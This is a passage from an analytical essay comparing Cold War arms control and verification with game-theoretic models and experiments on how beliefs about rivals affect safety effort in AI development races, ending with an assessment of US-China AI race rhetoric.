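On 8 May 1972 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was mining the ports of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally that received much of its aid by sea. Two weeks later he flew to Moscow, where on 26 May he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two arms agreements, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. As in 1963, a hostile act shortly before a deal did not prevent it.

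One agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. As a result, neither country could expect to attack first and escape retaliation. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of land- and sea-based launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

Both agreements relied on "national technical means" of verification, such as satellites, radars and listening posts. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide weapons from it. The negotiators limited things that could be counted by satellite, such as missile silos and large radars, so neither side had to admit foreign inspectors.

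The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites can't show. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed later in the decade. Both arsenals gained warheads while staying within the launcher limits. Arms control diverted part of the race into a form that was harder to check, as it had when testing moved underground.

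At the same summit the two leaders signed a statement of Basic Principles, renouncing attempts to gain an advantage at the other's expense. The two sides understood this phrase differently, much as they did "strategic stability" in Shenzhen. American officials thought it ruled out Soviet interventions in Africa and Asia, whereas Soviet officials saw it as recognition that they were equals and went on supporting revolutionary movements. When Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Angola and Ethiopia, many Americans felt cheated. The missile limits contained fewer ambiguous phrases, and the two sides could count silos without agreeing on what détente meant.

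### The treaty the Soviet Union secretly broke

The history of biological weapons is a grimmer comparison. In 1969 Nixon renounced them without asking for anything in return, a larger concession than Kennedy's test suspension and one that Osgood might have recommended. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

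The Soviet government then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

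Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Alibek was right, fear may have driven part of the Soviet programme, even though Nixon had really stopped the American one. But people who break a treaty have an obvious reason to believe the other side is breaking it too, and one scientist's recollections can't establish what Soviet leaders thought. In assurance game terms, outsiders couldn't tell whether the Soviet government was frightened and would have held back if it had believed Nixon, or was hostile and would have cheated anyway. Inspections might have helped in either case, by correcting the mistake or exposing the violation.

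The missile limits and the biological weapons ban date from the same year and the same friendly mood. Satellites could check most of the missile limits but not the biological weapons ban, because a laboratory making anthrax looks much like one making vaccines. The agreements' different outcomes are some of the best evidence from the period that verification mattered more than tone. The evidence isn't conclusive, since biological weapons were also easier to hide from the Soviet Union's own diplomats and much less central to its security than missiles.

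### Ford and Carter change the words

By 1976 détente had become a liability in American elections. President Gerald Ford, facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, said in March that he would no longer use the word. Yet in May he and Brezhnev signed a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which were meant for purposes such as digging canals. The treaty, which did not take effect until 1990, gave each side the right to send observers to some of the other's large explosions. This was a notable change for the Soviet government, which had spent years calling inspectors spies.

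Moscow could easily discount Ford's change of vocabulary, because American newspapers had widely reported the reason for it. President Jimmy Carter's speech at the naval academy in Annapolis on 7 June 1978 was harder to discount. Carter described détente as central to world peace, then condemned Soviet conduct in Africa, the Soviet military build-up and the treatment of dissidents. He said the Soviet Union could "choose either confrontation or cooperation".

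James Fallows, who had been Carter's chief speechwriter, wrote in 1979 that Carter had in effect made the speech by stapling together two memos, one from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who wanted to protect the arms talks, and one from national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, who wanted to press Moscow harder. The two halves didn't logically conflict, because a president can sincerely believe both that a rival is behaving badly and that a treaty with it is worth having. But listeners who knew about the quarrel between Vance and Brzezinski couldn't tell from the speech which adviser was winning.

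The Carter administration was also sincere in pursuing cooperation. In July 1978, according to documents released by the National Security Archive, Vance and the arms control director, Paul Warnke, were pressing Carter on the value of a ban on all nuclear tests. In June 1979, Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which capped long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at equal totals. Because satellites couldn't show whether a missile carried several warheads, the treaty counted every missile of a given type as having them if that type had ever been tested with them. This made it possible to verify the count by satellite, though the count was sometimes too high.

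The Senate never approved SALT II. Iran's revolution had cost the United States listening posts it used to monitor Soviet missile tests, and senators doubted whether it could still detect violations. A dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba caused further delay. The treaty had survived a year of harsh words, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate in January to postpone its debate.

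Both countries still broadly kept to the numerical limits. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but as president he respected its main limits until late 1986, while accusing Moscow of various violations. The limits were convenient because each side could watch the other's launchers and neither wanted to pay for a faster build-up. The unratified treaty lasted for years under a hostile president, which suggests that agreements can hold without friendly language.

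### 1983: from the "evil empire" to Able Archer

Reagan's best-known attack on the Soviet Union came in a speech to evangelical Christians in Florida on 8 March 1983. He was trying to turn them against a popular campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, and urged them not to ignore "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles.

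Moscow had more reason to worry about the second announcement. Reagan presented the shield as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and later offered to share it. But a working shield would have let the United States attack the Soviet Union and then stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Whatever Reagan intended, the project looked to Soviet planners like preparation for a first strike. The ABM Treaty had been meant to prevent this fear.

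Relations worsened in the autumn. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO officers held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

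Analysts still disagree about how dangerous this was. A US intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In a 1990 report, released in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel with access to secret files, criticised that confidence and warned that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using records from the Soviet Union's allies, that Moscow had understood Able Archer to be an exercise and had never come close to attacking.

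There is strong evidence that the alerts took place, but they may have been ordinary precautions. Records from East European capitals also may not show what a few sick and elderly leaders in Moscow feared. If the board was right, hostile signals damaged crisis stability within months. Their effect on the arms race is harder to isolate, because the new American missiles that arrived in West Germany that November had been planned since 1979.

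### The long wait after Reagan's softer speech

Reagan also became worried. In his diary on 18 November, he described the Soviets as "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them that nobody in Washington intended it. On 16 January 1984, he gave a televised speech calling for dialogue, in which he imagined an ordinary Russian couple and an ordinary American couple sheltering from the rain and finding that they had much in common. Some historians attribute this change to Able Archer, but Jack Matlock, the official who drafted much of the speech, traced the new approach to plans made earlier in 1983.

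Warm words were not enough to bring Soviet negotiators back to nuclear talks soon after the speech. They had walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles arrived, and they stayed away until March 1985. The speech also came at the start of an election year, which gave Moscow a reason to discount it. The two governments did sign the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) on 17 July, to add equipment for sending documents and maps over the hotline. They could improve the hotline without trusting each other about anything else, since both would lose from a war started by mistake.

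The larger change began when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* describes him as less tactical in his commitment to arms control than Khrushchev, who often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism. That summer Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests, including underground ones, and later let American scientists install seismic equipment near Soviet test sites.

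The Soviet test suspension was a fuller trial of Osgood's idea than Kennedy's had been. It halted an active programme, it lasted about eighteen months without reciprocation, and outsiders could check it with seismic equipment. It failed to persuade the United States to stop testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The suspension may still have made Gorbachev's later offers more believable, since he had given something up and had allowed foreigners with instruments onto Soviet soil.

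### The INF Treaty

Reagan had proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up their land-based medium-range nuclear missiles. Moscow refused, and many observers thought the proposal was designed to be refused, because the Soviet Union already had such missiles in place and the United States did not. After the American missiles reached Europe, the same terms looked more balanced. Gorbachev at first insisted that any deal also restrict SDI, and a summit in Reykjavik broke down over this in October 1986. He dropped the condition in February 1987.

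That June in Berlin, Reagan called on Gorbachev to "tear down this wall", but the negotiations continued, as they had in Kennedy's case. On 8 December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first agreement to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons. Their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within the treaty's three-year deadline.

Satellites alone couldn't verify compliance with the treaty, because the missiles were mobile and small enough to hide. The treaty therefore gave each side the right to count the other's missiles at declared bases, watch their destruction and make short-notice visits for 13 years. American inspectors also lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it, because the plant still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one.

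Inspection was also awkward for Washington. American negotiators had demanded visits to almost any suspicious site, which was easy to do while everyone expected the Soviets to refuse. When Moscow began to accept the principle, US agencies and weapons companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. In August 1987 the United States scaled back its demand, partly to protect its secrets and partly because the missiles were now to be eliminated completely, so a single one seen anywhere would prove a violation.

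### Comparing the three episodes

| | 1963 | 1972 to 1980 | 1983 to 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders said | Kennedy's peace speech, then his attack on communism in Berlin | Friendly principles in 1972; Ford dropped "détente"; Carter's divided speech | "Evil empire", then an appeal for dialogue, then "tear down this wall" |
| What they did | Suspended atmospheric tests; set up the hotline | Mined ports; froze launchers; Moscow expanded a secret weapons programme and invaded Afghanistan | Began SDI; deployed missiles; Moscow suspended tests and admitted foreign monitors |
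| What each side could check | Tests above ground and under water, from a distance | Launchers by satellite; almost nothing about biological weapons | Missiles, bases and a factory, through on-site inspection |
| What followed | Fallout fell; testing moved underground | Launcher limits held; warheads multiplied; the Senate never approved SALT II | Both sides destroyed a class of missiles |

Satellite surveillance best explains what the SALT agreements limited. It explains their timing less well, because the United States and the Soviet Union had been photographing each other for about a decade by 1972. It also can't explain the INF Treaty, which required inspectors that Soviet leaders had refused for thirty years.

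The Soviet Union bore a heavy military burden throughout the Cold War. Economic strain may therefore explain why its leaders were often willing to bargain, but not why they accepted a test ban in July 1963 after refusing one the year before. In the 1980s the burden was heavier, and Gorbachev felt it more acutely than his predecessors. Some of Reagan's supporters credit SDI with adding to the pressure. Yet SDI also delayed the INF Treaty, which went ahead only when Gorbachev stopped asking for limits on SDI.

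A change of leader is the strongest explanation of the 1987 treaty. Reagan softened his language fourteen months before Gorbachev took office and got little in return from the older Soviet leaders then in power. Gorbachev later accepted inspections and terms that they had rejected. But he also needed an American president who would agree to a deal, and Reagan's softer language may have made it easier to believe that Reagan would. The 1963 test ban came without a change of leader. Khrushchev, who had sent missiles to Cuba, agreed to it, which fits a shared fright or a common worry about China better than new intentions.

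These three periods don't isolate the effect of rhetoric. Leaders sent mixed signals in all of them, both when agreements succeeded and when they failed, so the presence of mixed signals can't explain why the results differed. Leaders also tend to speak more gently when they already expect a deal, so a warm speech may be a result of private progress. With three episodes and at least five plausible causes, a historian can make a convincing case for almost any cause.

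The cases do refute some sweeping claims. Kennedy and Reagan both gave hostile speeches in Berlin within six months of signing a verified agreement, so such speeches don't always prevent one. The Soviet biological programme showed that a friendly mood doesn't guarantee compliance. Working out how often mixed signals decide the outcome would require many more cases, including failed negotiations. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) studies failures alongside successes for this reason. One failure it covers is Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, which would have let each superpower photograph the other from the air. The offer was conciliatory and included verification, but Moscow rejected it within two weeks.

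## How beliefs about a rival change safety effort

Cutting corners on safety is harder to observe than treaties or missile silos, which leave records, because much of it consists of tests that a developer decides not to run. Most of what researchers know about its causes therefore comes from mathematical models, with a little from experiments.

A rival's words and actions can push a developer towards cutting corners by changing its beliefs about how bad it would be to lose, how close the rival is, and how careful the rival will be. A single mixed signal can move these beliefs in opposite directions. For example, if a president praises a rival government in the same week that a company from the president's country unveils a stronger model, the rival's officials may fear losing less but think the race is closer.

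### A race in which safety slows you down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later work on AI races extends or disputes. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

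A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − e if a rival does, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's win than its own. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s and the second team lets it win, the second team gets s(1 − e) on average. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its own safety just below s − D, which gives it a payoff of about s − D. It will overtake if

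s − D > s(1 − e), which means s > D/e.

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without making overtaking worthwhile. Its safety is D/e, capped at 1, where D is its lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 0 when enmity is 0.2, 0.50 when enmity is 0.4 and 0.75 when enmity is 0.8.

Only the ratio of the lead to enmity matters here, so a summit that halved enmity would do no good if the second team also announced a breakthrough that halved the lead.

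The calculation also uses only the second team's enmity, so the leader skimps on safety when the second team dreads losing, even if the leader would hardly mind losing. A leading country that denounces a lagging one may therefore make its own developers less careful, if this convinces the laggard that losing would be a catastrophe. Reassurance has to reach the lagging country to make the leader more careful.

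The leader must also predict how careful the second team will be. In the standard solution, the second team never abandons safety completely, because winning that way would guarantee a disaster. But if a leader with a lead of 0.2 is convinced that its rival is reckless enough to abandon safety anyway, it must cut its own safety to 0.2 to stay in front. The probability of disaster is then 0.80 at any level of enmity, so friendlier relations won't help unless they also change how reckless the leader thinks its rival is.

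### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different things. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to µ. When µ is large, differences in ability usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
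|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing is safest because it has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety barely improves that chance. A cut of ε raises the chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e), which is at least 1 in all three rows.

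A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, because it expects to be behind. The winner is weak only if both teams are, so this danger becomes rare as µ grows. When both capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will skimp if they are close in capability. The third row is an exception because µ is small there, so weak teams are common. Public information is safer in that case because it sometimes reveals a lead large enough to end the contest.

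Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information". They thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That no longer describes companies that publish test scores with each new model. The realistic comparison now is between the last two columns, where the advantage of secrecy is smaller and sometimes reversed. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which would increase enmity.

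### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added some. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is decisiveness, the extent to which a small lead settles the outcome. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

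The difference is clearest between equally capable states that know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut costs ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when s = 2/(me), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With enmity at 0.8:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a 0.2 lead in score wins | Safety of equal rivals | Probability of disaster |
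|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 62% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.25 | 75% |

In the original model, equal rivals take no precautions at all. Once luck matters enough, they can be level, hostile and careful.

This changes the result about information. When capabilities become public, some states learn they are far apart and relax, while others learn they are close and cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes riskier than private information once m passes 6. Below that, states do better when capabilities are public. States that know neither their own capability nor their rival's are still at least as safe as states that know only their own.

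Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are just as dangerous as the winner's, each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. With enmity at 0.8 and no information about capabilities, this change reduces safety by up to 40%. This version describes AI better, since companies in second and third place also train and release powerful systems.

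The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit the theory but can't test it. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built faster, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They treat this as a race under private information, in which a state that thinks it is behind takes more risks. They contrast it with the space race, where the launch of the Sputnik satellite publicly proved that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch their own within four months. But Sputnik also flew in October 1957, so the American response to Khrushchev's boast is hard to separate from the response to Sputnik.

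South Africa is their example of protective secrecy. It built six nuclear weapons without publicising them, and no rival raced to match it. But secrecy may not be the reason, because South Africa was also much weaker than the two superpowers it most needed to deceive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which states decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In that model, a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that is behind may deploy something dangerous because it has no other way to catch up.

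### Knowing what a rival is doing

In all the calculations so far, each side chooses its safety effort once. Real developers choose repeatedly and can respond to one another, so they need to know what a rival is doing as well as what it can do.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance their technology until they choose to stop permanently. While either firm is still advancing the frontier, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues once the chance of disaster in the next month exceeds the percentage by which that month's progress would raise its profits.

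If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. If news is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. When each firm knows that the other is rational, this requires very slow news. In the paper's running example, with time measured in years, racing leads to disaster after one year on average, and both firms can keep racing until disaster only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive.

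Distrust is far more damaging. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival is a type that will never stop, and news takes two years on average. The same example then has three zones:

| Probability each firm gives to a rational rival | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Endless racing between rational firms becomes rapidly less likely as trust rises |

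These figures are low because the danger is extreme. If racing brought a disaster every 20 months on average instead of every 12, the 17% threshold would rise to 38%. A leader who vows never to slow down is claiming to be the type that never stops and could push a suspicious rival below the threshold. A friendly speech that leaves the vow in place may do little to undo this, because a firm can be friendly and still never stop.

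Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help end the race. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational. If the news takes more than about 28 months, the firms can agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each firm prefers to wait and see whether the other has really stopped, so the race continues. Stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only if the news takes less than about 7 months.

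In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Disaster is possible only while the most capable system is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to match that research.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, but only by 10% if they paced themselves to what safety research can support. If racing carries a constant disaster risk of less than 10% a year, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so reassurance about a rival won't slow them. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. At risks in between, both racing and pacing can be equilibria, and beliefs about the rival matter most. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm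 to everyone else.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a system internally long before it releases anything, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The finding that ignorance of capabilities is safe applies when developers choose safety once, because knowing a rival's capability then mostly helps them judge whether skimping on safety could win the race. When developers are trying to pace themselves, the same knowledge helps them check whether the rival is keeping to the pace. Ding, who models warnings that reveal progress, lists a 2026 paper by Biais and colleagues among models of how gaps in what rivals can observe affect risk-taking and restraint.

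So ambiguity about capability should protect safety only under fairly narrow conditions. The rivals must actually be close in capability, since otherwise learning the truth would calm them. A small lead must be decisive, and enmity must be high. The rivals must have no understanding about pacing that ambiguity could undermine. They must also not respond to uncertainty with exaggerated fears, as the US Air Force did in 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the Manhattan Project as another case of such fears. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

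Company surveys give mixed evidence on how much beliefs about rivals matter in practice. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) asked firms how many of their competitors used AI and robotics, then gave a random half of the firms the true figures. Most firms had guessed much too low. Learning the true figures made firms plan to adopt more robotics but had no significant effect on their AI plans. These firms were buying technology rather than inventing it, and the experiment didn't measure safety.

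Some pressure to race doesn't depend on mistaken beliefs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which, above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. A signal that corrected every misunderstanding would not stop them unless it also changed the structure of the market or let them commit to restraint.

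### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival companies in a simplified AI race and analysed decisions from 338 people. In each round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6.

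From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

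These maximums create very different games. If each company stuck to one choice throughout, its average earnings would be:

| Choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10% risk, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game, in which Safe is better only if a player is confident enough that the opponent will also choose it. This trust threshold is about 68% at 60% risk and only 3% at 90%. By this calculation, people in the highest-risk group should have found it much easier to choose Safe.

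Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, would help explain their choices, and that prediction failed too. They later added the 10% group to test a prediction that the differences would be larger at low risk.

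Among the other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, the most consistent was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002). The coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds ratio is exp(0.607), or about 1.83. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, an Unsafe move by the opponent was associated with 83% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. A 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would become 65%, and an 80% chance would become 88%.

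The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both companies had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was statistically significant when the analysis controlled for a participant's first move (p = 0.048) but not when it didn't (p = 0.113). After a participant had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate reversed, and a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Perhaps participants who were winning by taking risks saw no reason to stop.

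The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new study should test them again with new participants. The analysis also can't show that one move caused the next, because both players' choices depended on everything that had happened before. In this game, a company's risk-taking could harm only itself, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

Participants couldn't send each other threats, reassurances or contradictory messages, and they could see exactly what their opponent had done. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people respond to visible corner-cutting, but it didn't directly test whether hostile words produce the same reaction. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), gave the game to leading AI language models, which followed more extreme policies than people did. Governments that take strategic advice from such models can't assume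 it will resemble a human adviser's.

To explain the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which players copy successful strategies. At 10% risk, the best strategy was to always choose Unsafe. At 60%, it was to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, and at 90%, to start Safe and then copy. These strategies broadly matched the behaviour in the three groups, but the model fit best when its players paid very little attention to which strategies earned more, meaning that much of what people did was close to random.

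### Which mixed signals should raise the risk

The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh include no messages. They predict what developers will do given certain beliefs, but whether a signal creates those beliefs depends on its credibility. Some combinations look much more dangerous than others.

If the side that is behind combines friendly words with a display of strength, the risk of disaster should rise. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 give a 50% probability of disaster. If the words lower enmity to 0.35 but the display cuts the apparent lead to 0.1, the probability rises to 71%. The same display from the side that is ahead should lower the risk by persuading the laggard that skimping on safety won't be enough to catch up, unless enmity is so high that the laggard becomes desperate.

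Restricting the laggard's supplies while complimenting it could raise or lower the probability of disaster. If an export rule widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the compliments keep enmity at 0.4, the probability falls from 50% to 25%. If the laggard instead sees the rule as an attempt to ruin it and enmity doubles, the probability rises to 63%. The rule lowers the risk only if the compliments keep enmity from rising by half or more.

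Harsh words should be safer than they sound when the rival can also observe restraint. The words may raise enmity, but visible precautions address the fear that the other side is reckless, and the experiment suggests that people attend closely to what an opponent has just done. If a developer promises care but its rival catches it dropping tests, that combination should be among the worst, because it gives the rival a reason to cut its own tests and to disbelieve the next promise.

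Vagueness helps most when a developer is vague about how strong its system is but open about how carefully it is working. In a close and decisive race, a company that published its safety procedures but not its best test scores would give rivals less reason to hurry and more reason to be careful. But companies have commercial reasons to do the reverse, because high scores attract customers.

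## What governments and AI companies say about rivals and do about safety

People who warn of an AI race with China may be describing a race that already exists, helping to start one, or using the warning as a pretext for policies they wanted anyway. More than one of these can be true. For example, a defence contractor could correctly report that China is catching up, frighten Congress into spending more, and do it mainly to win contracts.

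In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished race rhetoric from an actual race. They argued that the rhetoric is risky even if nobody is racing, because it discourages dialogue and could start a real race in which developers skimp on safety. This was mostly a prediction in 2018, but researchers can now compare it with several years of speeches, lobbying and company policies.

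### Is there a race?

*AI and Global Security* (2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and one between the United States and China. The race between companies is easy to see, since they release competing models within weeks of each other and publish scores to show who is ahead. It is harder to establish that the two countries are racing, because they may want different things.

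Chinese competition is real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that a lead disappears too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. But the same figures show a close contest, and in most of the race models close rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners on safety.

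China could also gain a great deal without having the best model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) notes that V4, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026, trailed American systems on benchmarks but might still reshape world politics. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that other countries are pushing out American suppliers, partly because Washington explained its export controls badly, and that China is ready to take those suppliers' place. Such losses would matter even if no one ever built superintelligence.

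The military danger is more speculative. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against racing but take seriously the fear that superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile shield. They also cite James Fearon's reply that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures.

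Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes a narrower claim, that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the strong version of this claim, which assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but considers it a fiction that the two countries are already racing to get there.

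The best evidence for this view is what the Chinese government has planned and paid for. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that China is running several different races, to make models efficient, get people to use them and put AI into physical machines.

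A strategy document that leaves out AGI is weak evidence that a government isn't pursuing it, since a government with secret ambitions could leave it out too. China's lack of centralised computing power is harder to fake, but the American government hasn't centralised computing power either, and American companies are racing anyway. Chinese companies could do the same, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. However, they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

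Rendall and colleagues say that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and the evidence supports little more than that. If they are right, American officials who assume China is bent on racing overestimate how much Beijing wants to win, and may discourage restraint that was possible.

### Does talking about a race help to create one?

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how claims about an AI arms race can produce their own evidence. Liu and Widder compared four groups of texts about DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025: American government documents, articles from Xinhua's website, discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

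The groups drew different conclusions from DeepSeek's use of Nvidia H800 chips to train R1. Nvidia had made these chips less powerful so that it could sell them in China under American export controls. American officials saw a gap in the controls and a reason to tighten them. Xinhua saw proof that the controls had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu praised the model but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

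R1 also performed well with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres, though R1's efficiency might have weakened the case for enormous ones. If officials would have called for more data centres however efficient the model was, their call is little evidence of what R1 showed.

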